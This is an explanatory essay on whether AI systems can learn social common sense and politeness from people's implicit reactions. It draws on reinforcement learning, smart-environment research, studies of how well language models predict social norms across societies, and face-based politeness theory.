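# Learning Social Common Sense from People's Reactions, and Whether It Can Make AI Systems Polite

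## The proposal and the argument behind it

Social common sense is the mostly unspoken knowledge of how people expect one another to behave in everyday situations. It includes knowing when to interrupt, how loudly to speak in a waiting room, and which news to keep until visitors have left. People learn much of it from how others react to them. Since the late 2000s, researchers in robotics and smart environments (rooms with sensors and software that respond to the people inside) have proposed that machines learn it the same way. The proposal raises the practical question of whether a system can work out from people's reactions which behaviour suits which situation, and the more philosophical question of whether people would then have reason to call the system polite and to trust it.

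### A message read aloud at dinner

Suppose a woman has friends over for dinner, and her voice-controlled home assistant reads one of her private messages aloud. She winces and a guest laughs, but nobody says anything to the device, and the conversation resumes. This type of mishap is familiar. In *Why Can’t Smart Phones be Polite, too?*, Chao (2011) started from the observation that phones interrupt and embarrass their owners and people nearby because they do not always present calls and messages at the right moment or in the right form.

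To learn from this evening, the assistant would first have to recognize that the wince and the laugh were reactions to something it had done, rather than to the soup or someone's remark. It would then have to work out what it had done wrong. It spoke while people were talking, it spoke loudly, and it read out a message that was private. Any of these could have caused the wince, and an assistant that blamed the loudness would read the next private message more quietly. It would also have to recognize that the mistake depended on who was present, since the host may be glad to hear the same message when she is alone washing dishes. Laughter often goes with pleasure, but this guest may have laughed from embarrassment or at the host's expense. Even if the guest was pleased, that wouldn't make it acceptable to read the message aloud, because the message was not the guest's.

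Even if the assistant correctly interprets the wince as evidence against reading the message aloud, it still doesn't know what it should have done instead. The right choice might have been to send the message to the host's phone, to wait until the guests had left, or to announce only that a message had come. The assistant also has to apply the lesson to new situations, such as a spoken reminder of a medical appointment on an evening with different guests.

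### Feedback and reward

Implicit feedback is a reaction, such as the host's wince, that carries information about a system's behaviour but was not intended to rate or teach the system. Explicit feedback is a rating, label, correction or instruction that a person gives in order to rate or teach the system. The host would be giving explicit feedback if she told the assistant never to read her messages out in company.

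Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, note that reactions require no extra effort from the user, because people scowl at robot vacuums whether or not the robot is learning. But the researchers expect reactions to yield less information than deliberate teaching in the same amount of time, and perhaps to be harder to interpret.

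A common tool for learning from reactions is reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system tries things out and shifts towards whatever has paid off. The situation (textbooks call it the "state") is the system's description of who is present, in what roles and relations, and what they are doing. An action is something the system can do there, such as reading a message aloud or holding it back. The reward is the number that the system tries to make large over time, and the policy is the rule by which it chooses what to do in each situation. Learning consists in changing the policy so as to raise the expected value of

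r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones.

What an assistant can learn from people's reactions depends on how its situation is described. In a made-up example, reading a message aloud earns +1 when the host is alone and −1 when she has company, and holding the message back earns 0. An assistant that can distinguish the two situations learns to read messages aloud when she is alone and hold them back when she has guests. If it cannot detect guests, and the host is alone on nine evenings out of ten, reading aloud earns 0.8 on average (0.9 minus 0.1). This is more than 0, so the assistant keeps reading messages aloud in front of guests. More feedback of the same kind does not help, because a wince can count against reading aloud in company only if the description includes the presence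 of guests.

The example also assumes that somebody supplies the numbers, as the programmer does in a video game. Nobody does this at the dinner table, so Cui and colleagues treat the reward as hidden. The system observes a reaction, whose probability depends on the person's hidden reward and on what the system has been doing, and must infer the reward from it. Converting reactions crudely into numbers can go badly wrong. If the assistant scores the wince as −1 and the laugh as +1, the sum is 0, as though nothing had happened.

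### Where the proposal comes from

The proposal grew out of work on meeting rooms at INRIA, the French national institute for research in computer science and control. In a 2006 article in ACM Queue, James Crowley, who directed a laboratory there, complained that information technology could not recognize people's social roles or predict which of its own actions would be inappropriate. He gave the example of a videoconferencing system. When the moderator of a meeting interrupts a speaker, the others should see and hear the moderator, but when two listeners exchange a small comment, the system should not transmit it to everybody. In both cases someone talks while another person has the floor, and the right response depends on who plays which role. Crowley therefore defined a situation as a set of relations between people and objects in roles. He compared everyday activity to a play with a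 shared script, and remarked that people consider it impolite to depart from the script.

In Crowley's design, an engineer wrote the situations by hand, starting from the actions the system could take and working back to the roles and relations that should trigger each one. Because human behaviour is open-ended, Crowley said the method suits activities with a well-defined script, such as a lecture. A dinner party hardly has one. He also acknowledged that "the system can see only what it knows how to see", which is the problem with the assistant that cannot detect guests. A year later, in *Learning Situation Models for Providing Context-Aware Services*, Brdiczka, Crowley and Reignier (2007) went further and concluded that environments and preferences vary too much for anyone to program the appropriate behaviour in advance. They suggested services that adapt to individual preferences as one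 way around this.

Rémi Barraquand and Crowley then turned this into a proposal about common sense in *Acquiring Common Sense Knowledge from Smart Environments*, a paper listed in dblp's bibliography *AAAI Fall Symposium 2010* (2010). They argued that machines should learn social common sense from implicit feedback in daily interaction with people, and that this requires the machine and the people to share an understanding of the situation.

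Other researchers at the time mostly drew common sense from other sources. The preface to the symposium's papers, *Commonsense Knowledge*, credits text mining, crowdsourcing and professional knowledge engineering with finally producing knowledge bases broad and deep enough for practical applications. Havasi, Speer and Alonso's *ConceptNet 3* describes a well-known example, a network of common-sense statements that the Open Mind Common Sense project had been collecting from online volunteers since 2000. Such a network can store the general statement that people dislike hearing their secrets read out. Whether this host minded, on this evening and in front of these friends, is a different kind of fact, which Barraquand and Crowley wanted machines to learn by taking part in the interaction.

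In his Grenoble doctoral thesis, *Design de technologies sociables*, supervised by Crowley and Patrick Reignier, Barraquand (2012) treated "polite technologies" as the way to acquire social common sense. His larger aim was to design "sociable technologies", which improve cooperation between people. In his account, being able to behave as the occasion requires is an important part of social common sense, so a machine that learns to associate situations with suitable behaviour acquires some of it. He proposed reinforcement learning as the method, which he and Crowley had already tried in experiments of 2008. But he also called it a "strong assumption" that people and machines can reach a mutual understanding of social situations while they interact. According to the longer abstract of the thesis, *Designing Sociable Technologies*, his experiments supported the learning method but also showed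 how far machines were from this understanding, which led him to look for a different theory of communication.

Researchers still pursue the general idea, though often on tasks with little social content. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up and place objects while avoiding obstacles, using rewards decoded from people's brain signals. The arm did significantly better than one trained on sparse rewards, and about as well as one given a detailed reward at every stage. This is evidence that involuntary responses can replace a hand-written reward when the task is physical and success is easy to define, but it is much weaker evidence about manners, because people may disagree about what counts as success.

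### Five premises

The question is whether social common sense that a machine learns from implicit feedback can ground politeness and trust, meaning give them a sufficient basis. People's reactions could help make a machine polite and still not meet this demanding standard, if the machine also needed something that reactions cannot provide.

"Ground" has another use in robotics, where grounding a word or concept means tying it to perception. Mavridis and Roy (2006) use it this way in *Grounded Situation Models for Robots*, subtitled "where words and percepts meet", and so does Crowley when he wants definitions grounded in the software that observes people. An assistant could tie the word "guest" perfectly to its camera images and still lack a sufficient basis for treating guests politely.

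The argument that learning social common sense from people's reactions can make AI systems polite has five premises. The list is a reconstruction. Barraquand and Crowley did not number their steps, and the last premise goes beyond the thesis abstract, where the stated goal is cooperation.

1. Rules, labels and text cannot supply all of social common sense.
2. People's reactions carry information about appropriateness, that is, about how well a behaviour fits a situation in the judgement of the people concerned.
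3. A system can tie a reaction to the right action and the right situation, and can generalise to new cases.
4. Behaviour that earns good reactions is polite.
5. Politeness learned in this way gives good reason for trust.

Premise 1, on the limits of rules, labels and text, differs from the others because it gives the reason for learning from reactions such as winces and laughter. If it were false, learning from reactions might still work but would be unnecessary. Crowley's own experience supports the part about rules. Recent work on robots shows that the part about labels is less clear-cut. *StARS* (Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues, 2026) uses explicit ratings of how appropriate a robot's action would be in a given scene. One of its two datasets, MannersDB+, contains 9,238 annotations of simulated living rooms by 444 people, about 21 per person and three per scene. The annotations cover nine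 tasks, including vacuum cleaning, carrying drinks and starting a conversation.

People disagree about the same action in the same scene, and an average over all of them hides this. StARS therefore borrows a method from recommender systems, which predict which products a customer will like. It treats each rater as a customer and each scene as a product, and predicts the score that a particular person would give to a particular action. The method improved agreement with the raters on both datasets. Labels can therefore capture individual differences, at least for scenes and tasks that somebody thought to include, so the case for learning from reactions has to rest on the cost and coverage of labels. Ozbey and colleagues describe personal ratings as costly and typically sparse. Text has also become a stronger alternative to reactions than it was in 2010, since they note that robots with language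 models can produce responses that fit a setting when given a rich description of it. Premise 1 is plausible if it means that labels and text leave gaps. The claim that they could never fill those gaps would need a separate argument.

Premise 2 requires only that reactions be informative on the whole, and it would be strange if a host's wince were unrelated to what she thought of the assistant's conduct. Premise 3 is much harder to satisfy, because the system must interpret each reaction correctly and link it to the right action. Cui and colleagues point out that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, that reactions come after a variable delay or even in anticipation of an event, and that a room usually contains other things to react to. Some expressions last less than half a second. People also disagree with one another, which makes the task harder still.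 Crowley's hand-written design allowed only one list of actions for each situation, and the ratings in StARS suggest that such a design must treat the particular person as part of the situation, or it will serve some people at the expense of others.

Premise 4 moves from psychology to a claim about what politeness is. Politeness here means behaviour that shows regard for other people's standing and freedom from imposition. Suppose the assistant discovers that adding a joke after each message reliably makes the guests laugh. Its reward goes up, even though the host's private affairs are as public as before. A defender can reply that the host's discomfort would also show in her reactions, and that a good learner would give it more weight than the guests' amusement. This may be right, but giving it more weight requires a judgement about whose reactions matter, which the learner can't get from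 the reactions alone.

Premise 5 concerns trust. Ozbey and colleagues observe that people may lose trust in a robot that repeatedly violates their expectations, even when it does its task correctly. This gives designers a reason to want polite machines, but it does not follow that politeness is a good reason to trust one. An assistant could learn to keep quiet at dinner parties and still pass the host's messages to an advertiser. Nobody at the table would know, so nobody would show the disapproval it could learn from.

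## Social common sense and what makes behaviour appropriate

Whether rules, labels and text can supply social common sense depends on what knowledge it involves. Much of it is knowing which behaviour is appropriate, meaning that the people concerned judge it to fit the situation. Someone can behave appropriately without this knowledge, or have it and still behave inappropriately. A tourist may take off his shoes at a house where this is expected only because they hurt. Similarly, an assistant that never speaks after six o'clock would have handled the host's dinner party well without any social common sense. A practical joker, however, knows what people expect and uses that knowledge against them.

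Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) found in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* that people differ widely in what they consider common sense. They also evaluated language models as if each were another survey respondent, and most scored below the median person.

### Law, morality, etiquette books and taste

Appropriateness overlaps with law, morality, written etiquette and personal taste but is not the same as any of them. Talking loudly on the phone in a railway carriage is usually legal, but fellow passengers mind. Crossing an empty street against a red light may bother nobody, even where it is illegal. Judgements of appropriateness depend on the people present, whereas a moral judgement is meant to hold whatever they think. Someone who condemns cruelty does not change their mind on learning that everyone in the room enjoyed it.

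An etiquette book records part of what people expected when the author wrote it, and often only people of a certain class. A dinner guest who corrects his neighbour's use of the forks may be right about the rules and still behave badly. Appropriateness also differs from taste, which is personal. A host can dislike the tune a guest is humming without thinking that the guest ought to stop. This distinction is the hardest to draw in research, because researchers usually measure appropriateness by asking individuals for ratings, and a rating can reflect a private preference, a moral view or a guess about what others accept.

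### Three hard cases

In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) show how judgements depend on the situation with the example of laughing, which is appropriate at a party but not at a funeral. The definition covers this case because it defines appropriateness for a behaviour in a situation, not for the behaviour alone. But "funeral" is too coarse a description of the situation, since mourners often laugh when a speaker tells a fond story about the dead, and keeping a straight face at that moment may seem odder than laughing. A system that stores one verdict for each pairing of behaviour and place will therefore make mistakes when the mood of a gathering changes.

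A kind act can embarrass the person it is meant to help. Suppose a woman knows that a colleague is short of money and pays for his lunch in front of the whole table. She means well and he is better off, but he would have much preferred that she speak to him privately. He judges the payment inappropriate, even though it was kind. The others at the table may have thought it a fine gesture. The definition refers to the people concerned but gives no rule for combining their judgements when they differ. As with the host and her amused guests, most of us would give the most weight to the person whose standing was at stake.

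A norm can be unjust and still be observed. In a club whose members expect women to keep silent at meetings, a woman who speaks behaves inappropriately in the members' judgement but does nothing wrong. Calling behaviour "appropriate" in this sense means that it fits the norm, not that the norm is good. Reserving the word for norms that deserve respect would hide the danger that a machine that learned from the members' frowns would learn to discourage women from speaking. The members may not even support the norm in private. Social psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when people go along with a norm because each wrongly believes that the others endorse it. In that case, a member may frown only because they think the others expect it.

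### Conventions, sanctions and norms

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, address why people keep up such patterns, including ones they dislike, in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They start from the view that the members of a society have no shared goal and disagree, often permanently, but still need ways of living together. A shared sense of what is appropriate helps by preventing or settling conflicts without anyone having to win the argument. They add that it can stabilize bad behaviour as well as good.

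In their theory, a convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. Its scope is narrow if it exists only within, say, a family, and generic if it holds across a large group of strangers. A sanction is an utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval. A behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning, with generic scope, encourages it or discourages its opposite. Waiting one's turn in a bakery is a norm on this account because strangers predictably grumble at people who push in, and they do so partly because people have grumbled before. One customer's complaint about another's perfume does not create a norm against perfume, because a single complaint is not a conventional pattern of sanctioning.

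On this theory, a pattern of sanctions is both evidence of a norm and part of what makes the behaviour a norm. That favours the second premise, that reactions carry information about appropriateness. But the pattern runs across many people, and a single host's wince could reflect her own sensitivities. An assistant that learns from reactions would need them from many people to tell a norm from a sensitivity, though it may need only this host's reactions to serve her.

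Leibo and colleagues also distinguish explicit from implicit norms. People can state explicit norms as rules, from proverbs to laws. Implicit norms are those that nobody can state precisely in a form the whole community shares. Their example is how close to stand to someone in conversation. People agree on clear cases of standing too close, but may not know why they comply or why they mind when others don't. As far as rules are concerned, this is the best argument for premise 1, because an engineer would have to state these norms precisely to program them as rules.

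The argument does not extend to text. A novel in which a woman edges away from a man who leans in too close contains an instance of the norm without stating it, and a language model trained on thousands of such passages may pick up the pattern. Leibo and colleagues model human decisions as "predictive pattern completion", in which the brain continues a sequence of past experience roughly as a language model continues a text.

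They illustrate the point with a cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but put stray phones aside. In 2016 AI safety researchers treated this as a hard problem, because the designer would have to build every such constraint into the reward. Leibo and colleagues reply that a language model already has this knowledge, so one can simply tell it to act as a human janitor would. They offer their picture of the mind as a useful model, not a description of how humans really are, so it makes it a serious possibility that text is enough but cannot establish it. The experiments below provide evidence on this question.

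Their last distinction is between strangers and intimates. Among strangers, generic norms govern what is appropriate, and no individual can change them alone. Among family and friends, what is appropriate depends on their history together, and one person's action can change it. For example, if friends take turns paying for dinner, whether one of them should reach for the bill depends on who paid last time, a fact that no general text contains.

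### The poliTE factors

The German research project poliTE studied appropriateness from the designer's point of view. Jacqueline Bellon, Bruno Gransche and their colleagues wrote that it depends on five factors: the type of action, the situation, the individual characteristics of the people involved, their relations to each other, and the standards of customary practice. In the example of the private message at dinner, the action is reading aloud and the situation is a meal in company. The host may be a more or less private person, the guests may be old friends or her employer, and her circle may or may not treat phones at the table as normal.

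A designer can use the list to identify what a system has to detect or find out, but not to work out how the factors combine. For example, close friendship can excuse a remark that custom forbids, but someone still has to judge how close the friendship must be. Leibo and colleagues explain how customary practice arises and persists, but give less guidance about what to measure. The two accounts agree most closely on relations, which are a separate factor in the list and distinguish strangers from intimates in Leibo and colleagues' theory. Individual temperament fits less easily into that theory, which treats norms as group patterns.

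The five factors also serve as a checklist for what a learning system's description of a situation should include. The assistant that could not detect guests lacked information about relations. The factors also suggest what a system may not be able to learn from text, since people write a lot about types of action, familiar situations and customs, but hardly anything about one host's temperament or her history with her friends.

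### Collecting norms by hand

Before language models could answer questions about manners directly, researchers tried to collect social norms from people. In 2020, Maxwell Forbes and colleagues built Social Chemistry 101, a collection of about 292,000 rules of thumb for 104,000 everyday situations. They took short descriptions of the situations, many of them from Reddit forums and an advice column, and paid crowdworkers to write the rules, for instance that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning. Workers then labelled the rules, recording among other things whether each one expressed approval or disapproval of the action, how strong the social pressure is and how many people would probably agree.

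Caleb Ziems and colleagues followed in 2023 with NormBank, a collection of about 155,000 norms that each tie a behaviour to a setting, the roles and attributes of the people there, and further conditions such as the country. Annotators marked each behaviour as expected, okay or unexpected in that context, so adding a condition could change the label. NormBank was an advance on context-free rules of thumb, and it comes close to the poliTE factors. But like the robot ratings in StARS, it covers only what somebody thought to include, and labels with two or three values don't distinguish slightly odd behaviour from outrageous behaviour. Researchers have since also used these collections as a source of test cases for language models.

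### Predicting the average American

The strongest evidence that text can supply social common sense comes from Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues' *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025). They combined 37 behaviours, such as crying, flirting and reading, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to produce 555 scenarios. There were also 555 American participants, who had each rated 50 scenarios in January 2023 on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario received about 40 ratings.

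The researchers asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to estimate the average rating that Americans would give. Its estimates missed the true averages by 0.68 points on average, and it came closer to them than any of the 555 participants did with their own ratings. In August 2025 the researchers repeated the exercise with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each came closer than at least 96 per cent of participants, even after the researchers rounded the models' estimates to whole numbers, the only ratings participants could give.

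The comparison favours the models, as Strimling and colleagues partly concede, because the models had to predict an average while the people gave their own ratings. If half of a group rates a behaviour 3 and the other half 7, the average is 5 and everyone misses it by two points, even those who know how opinion divides. The researchers respond that people rating appropriateness mostly report what they take the shared standard to be. That is plausible for shouting in church, but less so for behaviour on which people know they disagree. The difference in task may also explain why most models did poorly in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, who scored them as individual respondents.

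*Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), by the same group, removed the problem by giving 320 people the same task as the models, estimating the averages. Six language models still clearly beat the average person. People often gave extreme right-or-wrong answers even when the question was about an average. But different people made different mistakes, so pooling their estimates made them much more accurate. Pooling the models' estimates helped little because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Combining people's and models' estimates worked substantially better than using either alone, so ordinary people have some knowledge that the models lack, even about American norms, where the models are strongest.

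Some of the shared mistakes suggest what this is. Participants gave reading in church an average of 6.43, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73, and two of the three later models also estimated too low. Strimling and colleagues suspect the participants were thinking of hymns and prayers. All four models rated mumbling at the cinema far too harshly, perhaps because mumbling sounds bad in general but is the considerate way to talk during a film. These explanations are guesses. Any single mistake may also mean little, since GPT-4.5 underrated waving to a friend in one's own room by 4.7 points, while the later models were all within about 1.1.

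A language model's training text may contain averages so accurately because vast numbers of people contributed to it. The journal version of *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* refers to the idea that a language model is therefore a "distilled form of crowdsourcing". The more often people endorse a statement in that text, the more likely the model is to accept it. If that is right, models should do best on what many people have written about and worse on everything else.

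### Ninety societies

Eriksson and colleagues tested this across 90 societies. A survey of 25,422 people in those societies had collected ratings of 150 scenarios, which combined 15 behaviours with 10 situations. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating for each scenario.

Within a given society, the models' estimates correlated with the survey averages at 0.83 to 0.87, so they usually showed which behaviours people minded more. The models were much less accurate about how societies differ. The differences they estimated were less than half as large as those in the survey. For a typical scenario, the correlation between estimated and surveyed ratings across societies was only 0.23 to 0.33, so the estimates were a poor guide to where people would mind the behaviour more. The models distinguished societies fairly well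 on kissing and flirting but hardly at all on talking or reading a newspaper, possibly because people write more openly about differences over vulgar behaviour than over newspapers.

When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave estimates closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was second closest. Asking in the local language helped modestly. Algeria and Saudi Arabia provided a particularly clean test because respondents in both had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic. Eriksson and colleagues also compared the models with individual respondents. Averaged over the 90 societies, the lowest-scoring model was closer to the local norm than 46 per cent of respondents, and the highest-scoring model was closer than 82 per cent.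 In the worst case, one model was closer than only 2 per cent of a society's respondents.

The survey's samples were not representative, and on average 70 per cent of the respondents were students. But asking GPT-5 specifically about university students barely improved its answers about the differences. It is unclear whether the models lack the knowledge or the prompts failed to bring it out, and newer models may do better. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports a similar problem in a study of morality, where language models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of others.

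### What people do when someone breaks a norm

Social common sense includes knowing which behaviours are out of place, who will object to them, and how. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) took 450 violations from Social Chemistry 101 and asked 871 people how observers would feel and what they would and should do. The observers were family and close friends, acquaintances such as coworkers, or strangers.

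People's expected reactions varied greatly with how close they were to the person misbehaving. Direct confrontation, mostly with words, made up 35 per cent of the expected responses from family and close friends, 12.5 per cent from acquaintances and 8 per cent from strangers. Doing nothing made up 22 per cent for family and close friends, 38 per cent for acquaintances and 60 per cent for strangers. Yet anger, contempt and disgust rose from 47 per cent of the expected emotions among family and close friends to 65 per cent among strangers. If these expectations are right, the observers who disapprove most are the least likely to say so. This complicates the theory of Leibo and colleagues, in which sanctions sustain norms among strangers, although strangers may still convey disapproval by a look or by keeping away. Strangers' silence would also make it harder for a machine to learn manners from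 visitors.

Six language models overpredicted gossip and verbal confrontation where people expected restraint, though several shifted towards inaction for strangers. When asked what observers should do, the models switched from gossip to confronting the offender, while people still preferred restraint. The models also left out most of the shame and guilt that people expect family and friends to feel on the offender's behalf. Rai and colleagues had as few as three raters for some scenarios, with only moderate agreement between them, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. If the pattern holds, an assistant that relied on a language model to anticipate people's reactions would predict a rebuke after each blunder and might interpret the usual silence as a sign that it had done nothing wrong.

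### This household, this year

Even accurate national averages do not show how a particular family wants its assistant to behave. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) compared human and model judgements across countries and relationships, and found too much disagreement within cultures for a single national answer. Two friends who take turns paying for dinner are an extreme case, since their norm applies only to the two of them.

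Behaving appropriately also requires local knowledge of the physical surroundings. A robot asked to "bring her a glass" should fetch a clean one from the cupboard, not the half-full one beside the sink, even though the speaker did not specify which. *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026), by Matthias Scheutz and co-authors, tested language models on such requests in tasks like cleaning, tidying and serving, and found that even the strongest models struggled to pick the right object consistently.

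These gaps are in the training text and need not be limits of language models themselves. If the family writes down that Grandmother dislikes being interrupted and that Tuesday's guests are clients, a model can use the information at once. But families rarely write such things down, and may not notice that they have a rule until someone breaks it.

Changing norms raise a different problem, because the training text contains both old and new descriptions of manners. Eriksson and colleagues compared their survey with one from 2000 to 2003, using the 26 societies and 120 scenarios the two shared. They asked the models to estimate ratings for the present and for twenty years earlier. The models got the direction of change right for between 46 and 65 per cent of scenarios. Always guessing that people had become more permissive would have scored 56 per cent, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than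 that. Estimates from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to reflect, to some extent, which norms had shifted most, but this disappeared once the researchers removed the ten scenarios about listening to music on headphones, where the change is obvious. The two surveys questioned different people, so part of the measured change may not be real. Still, people's reactions have an obvious advantage here, because they reflect manners at the time they occur.

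### Norms for machines

Almost all writing about manners concerns how humans should treat one another. What is appropriate for a person may not be appropriate for a machine in the same position. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues propose that people act by answering the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" An AI assistant that asks this question has no settled way to interpret "a person such as I". It could model itself on a butler, a house guest or a telephone, and these models imply different rules about reading messages aloud.

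Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, tested whether the norms for language models differ from those for people. Participants earned a bonus if their rating matched the most common answer in their group, which gave them a reason to report what they thought others accept rather than their own opinion. In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom judged eleven ways of dividing £10 in the Dictator Game, where one player decides and the other has no say. Half of them judged divisions made by a person, and the rest judged divisions made by a language model to which a person had delegated the decision.

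Participants rated an even split as the most appropriate choice in both cases. But they rated eight of the eleven divisions, including the even split, as less appropriate when the language model made them. The largest gap was 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, for the division that gave the recipient £4. Neighbouring answers on that scale are two thirds of a point apart, so the gap was about a third of the distance between two answers. There was no reliable difference for very generous divisions, which gave the recipient £8 or more.

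The second experiment, with 1,505 people in the United States, used the Ultimatum Game, in which the recipient can reject an offer and leave both players with nothing. Participants thought it no less appropriate for a language model than for a person to reject a human's offer. They did think it more acceptable for a person to reject a language model's offer than the same offer from a human, even when the offer was more than half the money. Niszczota and Antoniou had predicted this effect mainly for stingy offers.

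People seem to allow a machine to enforce fairness on someone's behalf but judge it more harshly when it hands out the money. A system that copied human norms exactly would miss this. The effects are small, though, and dividing money between strangers in an online study is very different from behaving well at dinner. People are also writing more and more about what they want from machines, so later language models might well predict such norms from text, though neither experiment tested this.

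### How much of premise 1 survives

Premise 1 holds for rules, because people cannot state many of the norms they follow, but it needs to be narrowed for text. Language models now estimate how Americans feel about crying on a bus better than most Americans do, though in 2010 it was reasonable to doubt that a machine would ever learn this from reading. The information still missing from text is mostly local or recent, such as the habits of a household, the history between two friends, differences between societies that nobody has thought worth describing, and perhaps what people will accept from a machine.

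A gap in the text is not yet a reason to learn from reactions, because the host can simply tell the assistant what she wants. Reactions earn their place where people cannot put the norm into words, have not thought of it in advance, or find it awkward to complain. And a system that learns from them need not start from nothing. A simple way of combining the two sources is

estimate = (k·m + n·x) / (k + n)

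where m is the rating that a language model predicts from text, x is the average rating that the system infers from n reactions in this household, and k says how many reactions the prediction is worth. In a made-up example on the 0-to-9 scale, text suggests a 2 for interrupting a meal with a reminder, and the designer gives this the weight of ten reactions. Twenty reactions from a family that likes reminders average 8. The estimate moves to (10·2 + 20·8)/30 = 6, and the assistant starts to speak up at meals.

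The formula works only if people react and the system can turn their reactions into ratings. If guests disapprove but don't show it, n stays at zero and the assistant keeps acting on what it learned from text. If it instead counts their silence as approval, it will learn that the behaviour they disapproved of is appropriate.

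## Politeness and how it differs from appropriateness and kindness

An assistant could learn perfectly which behaviour people find appropriate and still not be polite. A passenger who sits quietly on a bus behaves appropriately, but nobody would praise his manners for it. A drill sergeant who bellows at recruits does what everyone expects, but he is not polite. Politeness can also be inappropriate, as when someone who sees that the kitchen is on fire begins by apologizing for the interruption. Kindness does not require politeness, and a polite act can be unkind. A woman who pays for her colleague's lunch in front of the whole table may be kind without being polite, and a landlord can be courteous while evicting a tenant.

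Politeness adds regard for other people's standing and for their freedom from imposition. According to Premise 4, behaviour that earns good reactions is polite. Testing this premise requires a more exact account of this regard, and of whether a machine can have it or only imitate it.

### Face

Most theories of politeness start from face, which the sociologist Erving Goffman analysed in his 1955 essay *On Face-Work*. He defined face as the positive value that a person claims for herself through the way she comes across in an encounter, and she cannot maintain it alone. A host who presents herself as composed and discreet needs the others to treat her that way, and they usually do, because an embarrassing scene is unpleasant for everyone. On this view, the guests who went on talking after the assistant had read out the host's message were being tactful. They acted as if nothing had happened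 so that she could do the same, but this also hid from the assistant some of the evidence it needed.

The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson built a theory on this idea in *Politeness: Some Universals in Language Usage*, first published in 1978 and expanded in 1987. They distinguished positive face, a person's claim to be thought well of, from negative face, the claim not to be imposed on. Many ordinary acts threaten one or the other. A request threatens the hearer's negative face because it presses her to do something, and criticism threatens her positive face. Speakers can also damage their own face, for example by admitting a fault when they apologize.

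Brown and Levinson ranked the ways of handling such an act from the least to the most cautious. Suppose the assistant has to tell the host during dinner that she has a message. It can say baldly, "You have a message." It can first show warmth by praising the soup (positive politeness). It can apologize for interrupting and add that there is no hurry (negative politeness). It can go "off record" and hint, perhaps by lighting up her phone, so that she can ignore it. Or it can say nothing until the guests have gone.

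Their theory is mainly about language rather than wordless signals such as a light on a phone. *Politeness in Human–Robot Interaction*, a study of a robotic arm and a mobile robot, therefore used three older rules from the linguist Robin Lakoff that also apply to behaviour without words: don't impose, give options and be friendly. The first two protect negative face and the third protects positive face, so the two theories agree on the basic concerns.

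### How serious is the threat?

According to Brown and Levinson, speakers choose a more cautious strategy the more serious the threat is. They expressed its weight as

W = D + P + R

where D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is the size of the imposition in the culture concerned. Here is the dinner party with made-up values from 1 to 5:

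| What the assistant does | D | P | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the host, alone at the sink, that a message has come | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Tells her the same thing during dinner | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Reads the message aloud during dinner | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Asks a guest, the host's employer, to repeat a request | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |

The assistant can speak directly at the sink, but at dinner it should apologize or hint. It should not read the message aloud, because the threat is so serious that no wording would repair it.

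These numbers can only rank cases, and even the ranking is not always reliable. A weight of 9 does not make an act one and a half times as threatening as a weight of 6, because there is no unit for social distance. The last two rows are equal only because of the scales used. If we double all the values for imposition, reading the message aloud scores 14 and the question to the employer scores 10. If we double the values for distance instead, the order reverses, with scores of 10 and 13. The ranking of the first three rows does not depend on the scales, because those rows differ only in the size of the imposition.

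The same difficulty arose in a German experiment. Lumer and Buschmeier (2022), in *Modeling Social Influences on Indirectness in a Rational Speech Act Approach*, asked 84 people how directly a woman would give her opinion of something another woman had made, such as a cake, on a scale from 0 (very direct) to 100 (very indirect). When she thought the cake deserved one heart out of five, the median answer was 34.5 if the baker was a close friend and 98.5 if she was a dreaded boss. The formula predicts this, because the boss has both more power and more distance, but it cannot rank the two cases in between until someone decides how much each factor counts. Participants expected more indirectness towards a distant colleague (85) than towards an easy-going boss (69.5), so distance seems to have mattered more than power here. However, "easy-going" may also have made the boss sound likeable, which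 is different from being close.

Being indirect is not always considerate either. Smith, Gorgemans and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Intentional Factors and Task Context to Predict Linguistic Norm Adherence*, point out that a long, hedged request imposes on the listener by taking up their time, and that it could fail badly in a search and rescue operation. They studied 2,208 remarks by people playing a cooperative board game, about 81 per cent of them direct. Their best model predicted whether a remark would be direct from its purpose and whether the players were close to losing, and it was right 67 per cent of the time. Always guessing "direct" would have been right more often, but it would have missed every indirect remark, and the researchers had given those extra weight. These factors are evidently not enough to predict whether people will speak directly.

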